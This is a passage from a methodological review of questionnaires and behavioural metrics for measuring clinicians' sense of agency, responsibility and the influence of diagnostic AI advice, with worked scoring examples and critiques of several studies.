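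Another influence statement is that the system's recommendations made the clinician question her own judgement several times. A good colleague has the same effect, and the judicial format is meant to make clinicians reconsider their judgements. Fregosi expects that format to lower perceived influence, but it could raise the score on this item if it works as intended.

Several statements also mention the system's "recommendations" or "advice". The judicial format gives no single recommendation, and in one version two systems argue for rival diagnoses. A clinician who reads that she "followed the system's advice" has to decide which system is meant and whether an argument counts as advice. If clinicians interpret the words differently in the two formats, a difference in scores may come from the wording.

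The responsibility part mixes a feeling with several beliefs. Two statements are about felt responsibility: that the clinician considers herself fully responsible for the outcome, and, reversed, that she feels less responsible because she followed the system's advice. Even the second presupposes that she did follow it. The others are about different things:

- whether other people would hold her accountable if things went wrong;
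- whether legal or financial liability rests with her;
- whether she is prepared to defend her decisions to a reviewer;
- whether it is her job to evaluate the recommendations critically.

A clinician's legal liability doesn't depend on how responsible she feels, and her beliefs about it are unlikely to change between two advice formats on the same afternoon. Averaging ratings of those beliefs with ratings of felt responsibility makes a real change in the feeling harder to see. If a format lowered both felt-responsibility scores by one point and didn't change the other four scores, the average would fall by only a third of a point.

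The clearest statements in the ownership part are that the decisions were entirely the clinician's own and, scored in reverse, that they seemed to belong more to the system. Two other statements are that she felt free to choose despite the suggestions and that she felt fully in control at every stage. Both are about control, so they belong to the sense of agency more than to ownership, and the first is nearly the opposite of two statements in the influence part about restricted freedom. In *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*, a study of autonomous technologies, Chen, Slade and colleagues found reason to separate even loss of autonomy from loss of personal control, which earlier research had conflated.

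The most troublesome ownership statement is that the clinician would have reached essentially the same decisions without the system. A clinician who saw the advice before forming a view may not know whether this is true. People who have just read a persuasive explanation can easily believe they would have thought of it themselves, in which case the tool's persuasiveness raises their ownership score. Researchers can test the statement by having clinicians make decisions without the system, so the item is more useful as a test of self-knowledge than as a measure of ownership.

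### Scoring one clinician

Fregosi and colleagues mark the reversed statements but do not set out a scoring rule. The natural one has two steps. First, flip each reversed answer:

*score = 5 − answer*

so that 1 becomes 4 and 2 becomes 3. Then average the answered items within each part. Averaging treats the step from "disagree" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", a convenient assumption that may not be true.

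Here is how an invented physician might answer the ownership part.

| Ownership statement, in brief | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I felt free to choose despite the suggestions | 4 | 4 |
| The decisions reflect my knowledge rather than the system's | 2 | 2 |
| I felt fully in control at every stage | 3 | 3 |
| I would have decided much the same without the system | Not applicable | none |
| The decisions were entirely my own | 3 | 3 |
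| The decisions seemed to belong more to the system (reversed) | 2 | 3 |
| The decisions rested mainly on my judgement | 2 | 2 |

Her six ownership scores add up to 17, so their average is 17 ÷ 6 = 2.83. Suppose her nine influence scores, after flipping, add up to 18 and her six responsibility scores add up to 22. Her averages are then 2.00 for influence and 3.67 for responsibility. On these scores, she feels strongly responsible for decisions that seem only partly hers.

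The single "not applicable" answer can noticeably affect her ownership average. If she had instead answered 1, meaning she would have decided quite differently, the average would have been 18 ÷ 7 = 2.57. If she had answered 4, it would have been 3.00. If a spreadsheet records "not applicable" as zero, the average is 2.43, which is wrong because she never gave that item a score.

Suppose many clinicians answer 1 after the single-recommendation cases but "not applicable" after the judicial ones, because two rival arguments make it harder to imagine deciding alone. For a clinician whose other answers match this physician's, the ownership score would rise by 0.26 even though she felt no differently. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how many statements a clinician must answer for a part to count, such as five of the seven. They should also report how often clinicians chose "not applicable"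 for each statement in each format, and repeat the comparison using only the statements that nearly everyone answered.

Adding the three averages would not give a meaningful agency score, because high influence counts against agency, while high responsibility and ownership count for it. The table shows four more invented clinicians.

| Clinician | Influence | Responsibility | Ownership | Simple total | Total with influence flipped |
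|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

All four clinicians have the same simple total. Clinician A felt free of pressure and thinks the diagnoses were hers, while clinician B felt pushed and thinks they were the tool's. Flipping the influence average (5 minus the average) gives A and B different totals, but C and D still have the same one. Clinician C feels fully answerable for decisions that do not feel like her own, while clinician D regards the decisions as her own but does not feel very answerable for them. A hospital would want to respond to them differently, perhaps by giving C more say in how she uses the tool and by reminding D that she is responsible for the records she signs.

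Adding up the 22 items instead of the three averages also distorts the score. Influence then gets 41% of the weight only because it has more items, 9 of the 22. Researchers should report the three parts separately. If they also want a single figure, they should choose the weights before seeing the data and explain their choice.

### What validation would involve

Validating a questionnaire means showing that it measures what it is meant to measure. *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* (Fischer and Schraffenberger, 2025) follows Boateng and colleagues in dividing the work into three phases. Researchers write the items, then pre-test and prune them, and finally check that the scale is reliable and valid.

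Fregosi and colleagues have published the first phase, which consists of the items, the three parts, and a statement that they built on earlier psychology. They don't report a review of the items by outside experts or clinicians, factor analysis, reliability figures, repeat testing, a comparison with related scales, or a check that the items mean the same to students and specialists. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published any of these steps. The scale may still be sound, but its scores have no established meaning yet.

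The Sense of Agency Scale is an example of the whole process. It measures a person's general belief that she controls her own mind, body and surroundings. Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017) began with 36 statements, 20 of them describing a *lack* of agency.

**Review of the items.** Tapal and colleagues had doctoral students and academics who knew the subject judge whether their 36 statements covered it. They then gave the statements to 236 students, asked the first 40 whether anything was unclear or ambiguous, and kept 13 statements. For a diagnostic scale, some of the judges would need to be clinicians, who would ideally explain each statement in their own words. If half of them took "manipulated" to mean "persuaded", the word would need to be removed. The answer options need the same review. *The development of a sense of control scale* noted that no earlier study had examined how participants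 prefer to report their experience of control.

Factor analysis finds groups of statements that clinicians tend to answer alike. A single underlying feeling, called a *factor*, may explain the answers in each group. A statement's *loading* on a factor is the strength of the link between them. A good statement has a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the others.

Tapal and colleagues expected their scale to have one factor, but two fitted better. These were positive agency ("I am in full control of what I do") and negative agency, the sense of being driven by something else. The two correlated at only −0.39, so many people who did not feel very much in control did not feel driven by something else either. "I am the author of my actions" sounds like the definition of agency, but it loaded on both factors (0.44 and −0.39), and the researchers dropped it before the next study. A statement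 about being completely responsible for the results of one's actions loaded at 0.51 on the same factor as the statements about control. People may not separate responsibility from control as sharply as the diagnostic scale does, at least when they think about their lives in general.

The two factors also divide exactly by wording, with all the statements of agency in one and all the statements of its absence in the other. Part of the split may therefore come from how people respond to negative statements. This is probably not the whole explanation, because only negative agency was clearly related to obsessive-compulsive symptoms (0.35, against −0.11 for positive agency). Either way, the split is a reason for caution about reverse-scoring "the decisions belonged more to the system" and averaging it with "the decisions were my own", which assumes that the two are opposite ends of one scale.

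A factor analysis would show whether the diagnostic scale really has three parts. The two statements about restricted freedom might well group with the ownership statement about being free to choose, and the liability statement might stand alone. The analysis needs many respondents. Tapal and colleagues used their 236 students to find the factors and a new sample of 408 adults to confirm them. A common rule of thumb is ten respondents per item, or 220 clinicians for 22 items. Fregosi planned to recruit at least 50 participants. That may be enough to compare two formats but not to establish the questionnaire's structure, and having each participant complete it twice does not produce 100 independent respondents.

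**Reliability.** The usual figure is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the items in a part move together. Researchers often take a high alpha as proof that the items measure one thing, but it isn't. Imagine six items, three on ownership and three on responsibility. Items on the same topic correlate at 0.8, and items on different topics at only 0.3. The average correlation over all 15 pairs is 0.5, and for standardised items the Spearman–Brown formula gives

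*alpha = (6 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5) = 0.86*

which most journals would accept as good, even though the six items plainly measure two things.

*AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), a study of writing with AI, averaged statements about being the author, being the main contributor and being "totally accountable for the text" into one ownership score (alpha 0.907). The high alpha shows that answers to the three statements moved together closely, but not whether an AI tool might change one and leave another the same. The average could hide such a change. *The New Social Image* (2026), in which people watched workplace scenarios, instead used parts of an established ownership questionnaire that has a separate subscale for accountability (alpha 0.80).

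**Repeat testing.** Two months after the first round, 91 of the students answered Tapal and colleagues' scale again. The correlations between the two rounds were 0.78 for positive agency and 0.74 for negative agency, as one would hope for a lasting belief. But if a clinician is asked again after two months how she felt about five particular diagnoses, her answers may change only because she has forgotten the cases. A better test would give her two comparable sets of cases in the same advice format, a week or two apart, and see how far her scores differ. A researcher can trust a difference between formats only if it is larger than this ordinary variation. To limit reactivity, Fregosi and colleagues suggest alternate forms of the questionnaire, fewer administrations or more time between them.

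Scores on an agency scale should correlate with measures of similar things, but not so strongly that the new scale is redundant. Tapal and colleagues found suitably moderate correlations between positive agency and both belief in free will (0.49) and the belief that outside forces control one's life (−0.35). A diagnostic scale would need similar comparisons with confidence and with trust in the tool. To measure trust, researchers could use the questionnaire developed and validated in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026), if its wording suits clinicians.

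Researchers can also test a scale on situations that ought to produce different scores. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes this approach with pairs of scenarios. In one pair, an AI travel agent either followed the user's instructions or booked for London, Ontario, when the user meant London, England. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) reports three studies with 409 people in total. On two new scales, human partners scored higher than a rule-based program, which scored higher than a program trained by trial and error, as the researchers had predicted. The items about a person's own contribution were noticeably worse at telling respondents apart than the items about the partner or the team, which is discouraging for measuring agency.

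Researchers could test the questionnaire by comparing clinicians who see only a neatly arranged list of test results with clinicians who must enter whatever diagnosis the tool gives. If ownership and influence scores did not differ clearly between the two groups, the scale would be of little use for comparing subtler designs.

A questionnaire has **measurement invariance** if people with the same underlying feeling give the same answers on average, whatever group they belong to. Without it, a difference between groups may come from the questions rather than from a real difference in feeling. Testing for it is essential for Fregosi and colleagues, who recruit both medical students and clinicians and plan to compare levels of experience.

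A student and a consultant may feel equally responsible for their diagnoses but answer an item about legal liability differently. The consultant strongly agrees that she is legally liable, while the student strongly disagrees because her supervisor would normally answer for her decisions. That item alone puts the consultant half a point higher on the responsibility average (3 ÷ 6), and an equally large difference on the item about whom other people would hold accountable would widen the gap to a full point. A researcher might then report that responsibility grows with experience, when the gap reflects only the students' understanding of their legal position. The usual remedy is to test whether loadings and typical answers are the same in both groups, and to drop or separate the items that fail. The same test should cover any translation and, because of the problem with the word "recommendation",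 the different advice formats.

### Other questionnaires a study could use

The Sense of Agency Scale has been through most of these steps, but it would be a poor outcome measure for a diagnostic experiment because its items are about what a person does in general. Scores that stay stable for two months should hardly change after five cases with a new tool, and if they did, something would probably be wrong with the scale. It is better suited to describing participants before the experiment. A researcher could then test whether clinicians who generally feel less in control react more strongly to AI advice.

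Tapal and colleagues validated only the Hebrew version and warned that an English translation would need its own study. Other researchers have since validated versions in French (*Measuring the Sense of Agency*), German (*A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale*), Italian (*Validation of the Italian Sense of Agency Scale*) and Turkish (*A Turkish translation and validation of the Sense of Agency Scale (SoAS-TR)*). The Italian version would suit the participants Fregosi and colleagues recruit in Milan.

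The Sense of Agency Rating Scale, which Polito and colleagues developed for hypnosis, comes closer to measuring agency in a single experience. *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues*, a virtual-reality study, used a general version with ten statements about the task a person has just done. Some are about involuntariness, such as whether the person chose how to respond. Others are about effortlessness, which in hypnosis is a sign that actions are happening by themselves, but in diagnosis is ambiguous. An experienced physician who recognises shingles without effort can reasonably consider the diagnosis her own, while a novice may find a case effortless because the tool supplied the diagnosis.

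A much shorter option comes from the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, a questionnaire about why people engage in a task. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) adapted its four items on perceived choice for laypeople picking exercises for fictional characters. Participants rated whether they had a lot of choice, were free to choose what they thought best, made recommendations in the way they wanted, and were strongly influenced by the AI (reverse-scored).

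The average of the four items differed between advice formats in this analysis of more than 600 people, so the items can detect the kind of change that interests diagnosis researchers. But they do not cover ownership or responsibility. The reversed item also combines influence with choice, which Fregosi and colleagues keep separate, and people who work without AI, as one of the five groups did, cannot sensibly answer it.

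Fischer and Schraffenberger propose a scale for a different concept, *cognitive engagement*, by which they mean critical thinking and reflection during the decision. They collected statements from seven existing questionnaires and reworded them for decision support. They derived three statements from the Sense of Agency Scale: that the clinician feels in control of the decision, that she makes the final decision and is not merely following the recommendation, and that the system supports her own reasoning. The second statement combines two claims, so a clinician who makes the final decision *by* following the recommendation cannot answer it well.

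Fischer and Schraffenberger's paper is most useful for choosing between items about the decision-support system (DSS), such as "The DSS helped me to evaluate the recommendation", and items about the person, such as "I evaluated the machine recommendation". They prefer the first kind because they want to judge systems. The second kind is safer for measuring agency, because a clinician who checks everything thoroughly without the tool's help would have to disagree with the first statement and would look disengaged.

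Engagement also differs from agency. A physician may think hard about a diagnosis and still credit the tool with it, or make a snap judgement and feel that it is entirely her own. Measuring both could show whether advice formats that make clinicians think harder also strengthen their sense of agency. The proposed scale is unfinished, but *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) offers a validated scale for the related habit of checking and questioning generative AI output.

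The closest short alternative to the 22 items comes from *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), an experiment on preparing for a negotiation. It measured decision agency with three items, on controlling the process, being able to use or ignore suggestions, and feeling constrained by the system (reverse-scored). Three more items measured ownership by asking whether participants felt that the work was their own, that it reflected their reasoning, and that they were responsible for it. Researchers could quickly reword all six for diagnosis, but should score the responsibility item separately.

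| Questionnaire | What people rate | Length and options | State of testing | Best use in a diagnostic study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fregosi and colleagues | The cases just completed | 22 items, four options and "not applicable" | No validation published | After each advice format, with the parts reported separately |
| Sense of Agency Scale | Themselves in general | 13 items, seven options | Validated in several languages | Once, before the first case |
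| Sense of Agency Rating Scale, general version | The task just completed | 10 items, seven options | Adapted from a hypnosis scale | Exploring whether decisions felt involuntary |
| Perceived-choice items | Freedom during the task | 4 items, five options | Adapted from an established inventory; differed between advice formats | Comparing formats, if freedom of choice is the question |
| Fischer and Schraffenberger's proposal | How the system supported thinking | Not settled | Items proposed only | A source of wording |
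| Six items on agency and ownership | The preparation just completed | 6 items, seven options | Written for one experiment | A short set to adapt |

A researcher who cannot wait for a validated scale could take four statements from Fregosi and colleagues: that the clinician felt fully in control, that the decision was entirely their own, that it belonged more to the system (reverse-scored), and that they consider themselves fully responsible for the outcome. These are short enough to use after every case, and they apply whether or not the clinician followed the advice and however many systems gave it. Using seven answer options would leave more room to record small changes. The four statements are no better validated than the full scale, so the researcher should first pilot them with a dozen or so clinicians and ask what they took each statement to mean.

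## Measuring influence by ratings and by changed answers

The physician on the ward changed her diagnosis from heart failure to pulmonary embolism after she saw the tool's list and re-examined the leg. A researcher can measure the tool's influence by asking her how much it affected her diagnosis (*perceived influence*) or by comparing her diagnoses before and after the advice (*behavioural influence*). The literature calls both "influence", but the two measures can give different results. She may say she changed her mind because of what she found in the leg, although she would not have re-examined it without the tool.

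*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of advice from conversational AI, treats ratings and changed answers as separate outcomes and adds a third, how people regard the AI. It notes that reviews of the field warn against using self-reported trust to stand in for changed decisions.

### Asking clinicians how far the tool influenced them

To rate influence, the physician has to compare her diagnosis with the one she would have made without the tool. In the human-first order she wrote that diagnosis down, so she can answer largely from memory, but in the AI-first order she never formed it and has to guess. Part of any difference in ratings between the two orders may therefore come from how hard the question was to answer.

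The verb in the question matters as well.

| Wording | What a clinician must believe to agree | Likely answer from the physician on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| The tool affected my diagnosis | It made some difference, good or bad | Agree |
| The tool helped me reach my diagnosis | It made a difference for the better | Agree, unless she learns that the diagnosis was wrong |
| The tool steered me towards a diagnosis | It set the direction of her thinking | Unsure |
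| The tool manipulated my diagnosis | It changed her mind by unfair means | Disagree |

Asking clinicians about "help" will miss the influence of bad advice, and asking about "manipulation" will miss nearly all ordinary influence, which is a weakness of the influence items in the 22-item scale. It is safer to ask a neutral question, such as "How much did the tool change your view of this diagnosis?", with answers from "not at all" to "completely", and then to ask whether the change was welcome.

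Researchers also have to choose when to ask about influence. The trade-off is the same as for agency items, but a single rating for a whole block also cannot be matched to the particular diagnosis that the tool changed. Ratings after each case can be matched, but a clinician who has just said the tool didn't influence her may want her next answer to be consistent with that. Asking after a random third of the cases is a reasonable compromise, since she won't know in advance after which cases she will be asked.

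### Working out influence from the answers

The simplest behavioural figure is the agreement rate:

*agreement rate = cases in which the final diagnosis matches the advice ÷ all cases*

It is a poor measure of influence, because clinicians often agree with a tool before they see its advice. The switch rate leaves those cases out:

*switch rate = cases in which the clinician first disagreed and then adopted the advice ÷ cases in which she first disagreed*

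A hypothetical clinician diagnoses 20 patients, first on her own and then after seeing the tool's advice. Her first diagnosis matches the tool's in 12 cases, and she switches to the tool's answer in five of the other eight. Her final agreement is (12 + 5) ÷ 20, or 85%, but the tool changed only five of her 20 answers, so final agreement can make her look more reliant on the tool than she was. Her switch rate is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%, when calculated over the cases where she first disagreed. Some researchers divide switches by all cases and would report 25% under much the same name, so a switch rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

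The gap between agreement and influence can be much wider in practice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, had eight radiologists look for prostate cancer on 75 MRI scans each, first alone and then with an AI prediction. Final agreement with the AI averaged 75.5%, but the radiologists had already agreed with it on about 52 of the 75 scans before seeing its prediction. They switched to its answer on fewer than five of the remaining 23 or so, a rate of 20%. Individual radiologists also varied widely. One disagreed with the AI on eight scans and switched on six of them, while another disagreed on 23 and switched on two.

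If clinicians give a probability instead of a single diagnosis, researchers can measure smaller movements with the *weight of advice*:

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*

If a physician puts the chance of embolism at 30%, sees advice of 80% and changes her estimate to 60%, she has moved 30 of the 50 points between her first estimate and the advice, so the weight of the advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it in full.

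The weight is undefined if a physician's first answer equals the advice. If the two are close, small changes produce extreme values. For example, moving from 78% to 82% after advice of 80% gives a weight of 2. Some versions of the formula ignore plus and minus signs, so a physician who drops from 30% to 20% after advice of 80% gets a weight of 0.2, as though she had moved towards the advice. Researchers should keep the signs and decide in advance how to handle first answers within, say, five points of the advice.

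Probability estimates also reveal influence that a switch rate misses. A physician who puts the probability of embolism at 60%, sees the tool's estimate of 90% and moves to 80% has not changed her diagnosis, but she may now skip a test she would have ordered. One participant in the study by Chen and colleagues remarked that the AI reinforced decisions to call scans negative, an effect that a switch rate would also miss.

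The opposite error is to credit the tool with changes that would have happened anyway. Clinicians sometimes change their minds when they look at a case a second time, even without advice. A fair test therefore needs some cases that they review twice without advice, so that the researcher can subtract the changes that come from the second look alone.

### Why the AI-first order needs a control group

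When clinicians see the advice from the start, they record no initial answer, so researchers can't calculate a switch rate or a weight of advice. They can only measure how often clinicians agree with the tool, which doesn't separate the diagnoses it changed from those clinicians would have made anyway.

This problem arises in Chen and colleagues' follow-up, in which the same eight radiologists saw the AI's prediction immediately. The radiologists agreed with it on 78.4% of scans, and Chen and colleagues label all of these "follow AI". But in the earlier study, the radiologists had agreed with the AI on about 70% of scans before seeing its prediction, so they would probably have read many of the "follow AI" scans the same way alone. The rise from 75.5% to 78.4% is also hard to interpret, because the radiologists had received feedback on their earlier performance and half of the scans were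 new.

The remedy is a control group that diagnoses the same cases without advice. The researcher compares the control group's answers with the advice they would have received:

*influence on agreement = agreement in the advice group − agreement in the control group*

Suppose clinicians are randomly assigned to work with or without a tool's advice, so that the two groups are comparable. If those with advice match the tool's diagnosis in 85% of cases and those without it in 60%, the advice raised agreement by 25 percentage points. This difference between groups doesn't show which clinicians changed their minds or on which patients. It is also a net figure, so a clinician who rejects a diagnosis because the tool suggested it cancels out a colleague who accepts one for the same reason.

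Recording clinicians' first answers before they see the AI's advice makes a study more informative, but it may also alter the result, because clinicians who have written down an answer may be less willing to change it. The switch rate from a human-first study is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much the same tool would influence clinicians who see its advice before answering.

### Influence in four diagnostic studies

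The most detailed attempt to measure behavioural influence in medicine comes from Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*. They object that agreement rates ignore the first answer and that switch rates ignore whether a switch was for the better. Their framework sorts every case by whether the first diagnosis, the advice and the final diagnosis were right. With two possible answers, that produces eight patterns. In four of them, the clinician and the tool start out in disagreement:

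| First diagnosis | Advice | Final diagnosis | What the clinician did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted a useful correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected a useful correction |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted misleading advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Followed misleading advice |

In the other four patterns they start out in agreement, and the clinician usually keeps her answer.

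Campagner and colleagues use these counts to derive more than a dozen metrics. These include the share of answers that changed, the share that changed to match the tool, the balance of good changes over bad ones, and comparisons of error rates with and without the tool.

The **influence index** measures how much closer clinicians moved to the tool, after an allowance for chance:

*influence index = chance-adjusted agreement of final answers with the advice − chance-adjusted agreement of first answers with the advice*

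A common way to adjust for chance is (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). In the 20-case example, suppose the question is yes-or-no and guessing would produce 50% agreement. First answers score (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.20 and final answers score (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.70, so the index, the difference between them, is 0.50. Here the index is twice the rise in agreement. It does not depend on whether the advice was right.

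**Self-anchoring bias** compares how often clinicians rejected a useful correction with how often they accepted one. It is a ratio of odds, where the odds of each outcome are the number of decisions with that outcome divided by the number without it. If clinicians rejected a useful correction in 130 of 1,000 decisions and accepted one in 21, the ratio is (130 ÷ 870) ÷ (21 ÷ 979), or about 7. A ratio above 1 means that rejections outnumber acceptances. **Automation bias** is the same calculation for bad advice, comparing how often clinicians followed it with how often they resisted it.

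**Appropriate reliance** is the share of cases in which the clinician responded well to the tool's advice, for example by accepting a useful correction, resisting misleading advice, or abandoning a wrong answer that the tool shared. If she and the tool agreed and she kept her answer, the case counts only if her confidence rose when the answer was right or fell when it was wrong. **Appropriate influence** rescales this share so that 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance.

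Campagner and colleagues applied the framework to four earlier studies, all in the human-first order. By their count, 330 clinicians made over 15,000 decisions, but the samples they describe add up to 314 people.

| | Endoscopy | Spine X-ray | ECG | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Cases per person | Up to 90 video clips | 12 | 20 | 120 |
| Accuracy of the tool | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
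| Final agreement with the tool | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Answers that changed | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Answers that changed to match the tool | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |

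The X-ray and MRI columns are evidence against using agreement rates to measure influence. Clinicians ended up agreeing with the tool 72% of the time in the X-ray study and 71% in the MRI study, but they changed four times as large a share of their answers in the X-ray study. Agreement was highest in the endoscopy study, at 81%, but clinicians changed only 8% of their answers there.

The X-ray study's influence index of 0.27 is roughly double the net rise in agreement with the tool, so it does not mean that the tool influenced 27% of decisions. In that study, 19% of answers changed to match the tool and about 5% changed away from it, a net rise of roughly 14 points. The index is based on only 84 decisions, from seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so it is weak evidence that X-ray tools influence clinicians more than other tools do. The endoscopy result is based on far more data, but participants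 in that study watched each clip a second time with the AI's markings on it, and the second viewing itself may have caused some of the changes.

The self-anchoring figure of 6.94 shows that the radiologists in the MRI study rejected far more useful corrections than they accepted. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists ignored correct advice too often, and they suggest an information campaign about what the technology can do. The radiologists' own accuracy weakens that conclusion and makes "bias" a harsh word for their reluctance to change their answers. They were right on 79% of scans without help, and the tool was right on 80%. If their errors were independent of the tool's and the question was yes-or-no, the tool would have been right in about 52% of disagreements. A radiologist who always kept her own answer would have done almost as well as one who always accepted the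 tool's. The radiologists could not tell which advice was correct, and their very low automation bias of 0.02 shows that keeping their own answers helped them avoid the tool's errors.

To support the campaign, Campagner and colleagues calculate that clinicians would need to use the tool on only 19 scans to avoid one error. They derive this from a standardised effect size, using a formula borrowed from clinical trials. Counting the changed answers directly gives a smaller benefit of about one extra correct answer in every 90 scans, because radiologists changed 6% of their answers and corrections exceeded new errors by 18% of all changes.

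Appropriate influence can count a good response against the clinician. If a radiologist is right and already sure, and the tool agrees, the case counts against her unless her confidence rises. On a six-point scale, she may have no room to raise it. This could explain part of the −0.59 for MRI, where clinicians and the tool were usually both right. The overall MRI influence index also fits poorly with the subgroup results, which all lie between 0.03 and 0.18. The tool's influence in that study was probably small but not zero.

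The advice influenced some groups much more than the averages suggest. Novices reading ECGs changed a quarter of their answers after seeing the diagnostic advice, always to match the tool. Their influence index was 0.41, compared with 0.13 for experts. In the X-ray study, the less confident clinicians had an even higher index, 0.46, but they made slightly more changes for the worse than for the better. Strong influence therefore doesn't always improve answers, though the X-ray subgroups contain only a few people each.

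Campagner and colleagues also report that adding explanations made clinicians more resistant to correct advice in the MRI and ECG studies. The ECG comparison is not a fair test of explanations, because clinicians saw the explanation only after they had revised their diagnosis in light of the advice, which left less to change, and because a cardiologist had deliberately made 40% of the explanations wrong or not fully relevant. The researchers warn against generalising because they did not correct for the many comparisons they made.

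By design, their framework does not measure what clinicians feel. It can show that a tool changed a quarter of the novices' answers, but not whether the novices noticed its influence.

### Explanations that persuade whether or not the advice is right

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help clinicians separate good advice from bad. The participants were 257 medical students in China. Each worked through 15 cases and chose among five medicines, so the task was prescribing, not diagnosis. Students first spread 100 percentage points over the five options, then predicted how much more concentrated their answer would become after they saw the AI's advice. They then saw the advice, which came from GPT-4o and was right 73% of the time, and spread their points again. Half of the students received an explanation with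 the advice. Students earned more for accurate answers and accurate predictions.

| Average share of points on the correct medicine | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| When the advice was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the advice was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. Because the advice was usually right, the net effect was a gain of about 3.3 points. The harm was greatest for students who had initially favoured the correct medicine and then saw wrong advice. They ended with 35.7% of their points on the correct option without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Most of their shift away from the correct option occurred even without an explanation.

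Khanna and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way language models produce explanations. The model writes a fluent argument for whatever it has recommended, so a good argument is not evidence that the recommendation is correct. They argue that students nevertheless treat it as evidence.

The experiment contains two measures of trust, and neither is a questionnaire. *Expected trust* comes from the students' predictions. The researchers scored how concentrated an answer was by adding up the squared shares, so that 20% on every option scores 0.2 and 100% on one option scores 1. Then:

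*expected trust = (predicted score − current score) ÷ (1 − current score)*

A student who starts at 0.2 and expects to reach 0.68 has an expected trust of 0.6. *Revealed trust* comes from what the student did next. It is the accuracy that the AI would need to have for her change to be reasonable under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. With five options, the implied accuracy *m* satisfies

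*odds after advice = odds before advice × 4m ÷ (1 − m)*

where the odds are those of the recommended medicine. A student who raises it from 30% to 85% is treating the AI as about 77% accurate. (The paper works through the same case and gives 85%, which does not follow from its formula.)

| | Advice right, no explanation | Advice right, explained | Advice wrong, no explanation | Advice wrong, explained |
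|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected trust | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Revealed trust (implied accuracy) | 84% | 88% | 76% | 79% |

Explanations raised revealed trust by three or four points whether the advice was right or wrong. Khanna and colleagues call every figure above 73% over-reliance. That label fits the 79% for wrong advice, but it is too strict for right advice, since a student who recognises a sound recommendation should trust it more than average. The effect of explanations on expected trust is less certain, and could be due to chance in cases where the advice was wrong.

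Explanations also made students more confident. When the advice was wrong, their concentration score rose from 0.84 without an explanation to 0.89 with one. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' performance by 6.6 points if the advice gave percentages for two medicines, compared with 3.1 points if it named a single one.

Khanna and colleagues did not ask the students whether the choice of medicine felt like their own. An explanation could plausibly strengthen that feeling as well as the tool's influence, because students can adopt the reasons it gives and later remember them as their own. If so, a tool that explains its advice would change more answers without making users feel less in charge. This is a guess, but it is a good reason to measure influence and sense of agency in the same experiment.

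### When felt and actual influence disagree

Combining the two measures gives four possibilities. The table applies them to the physician on the ward, with different versions of what she did.

| | The tool changed her diagnosis | The tool did not change her diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **She says it influenced her** | Accurate. She knows that embolism was the tool's idea | Over-attribution. She had already settled on embolism but gives the tool the credit |
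| **She says it did not** | Illusion of independence. She believes she would have thought of embolism anyway | Accurate. She considered the tool's suggestion and kept "heart failure" for her own reasons |

The over-attribution cell needs careful interpretation. A tool that only confirms a physician's diagnosis can still raise her confidence, so she is right to say it influenced her if she means that it reassured her.

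The best numbers on how often people misjudge what influenced them come from outside medicine. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read AI summaries alongside user reviews and ranked how helpful each had been. They ranked the AI summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of observations, although the summary had moved their opinions more in about 27% to 28%. The reverse error, giving the summary too much credit, occurred in about 5%. People did have some sense of what influenced them, since the sources they ranked higher tended to move their opinions more (correlations of about 0.22 to 0.25 in magnitude). Asking about helpfulness may also have contributed to the mismatch, because a summary can change someone's mind without seeming helpful.

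People may also misjudge how they use AI in general. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's accounts of their chatbot use with their donated chat histories. "Decision-maker" ranked third among the roles that people reported for the AI, but first in the histories. After seeing a report of how the researchers had classified their chats, 92% agreed that it was accurate. A clinician who is shown her first and final answers might likewise revise her view of how independent she had been.

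Ratings can also suggest a difference in influence that doesn't appear in people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more convincing and more trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions.

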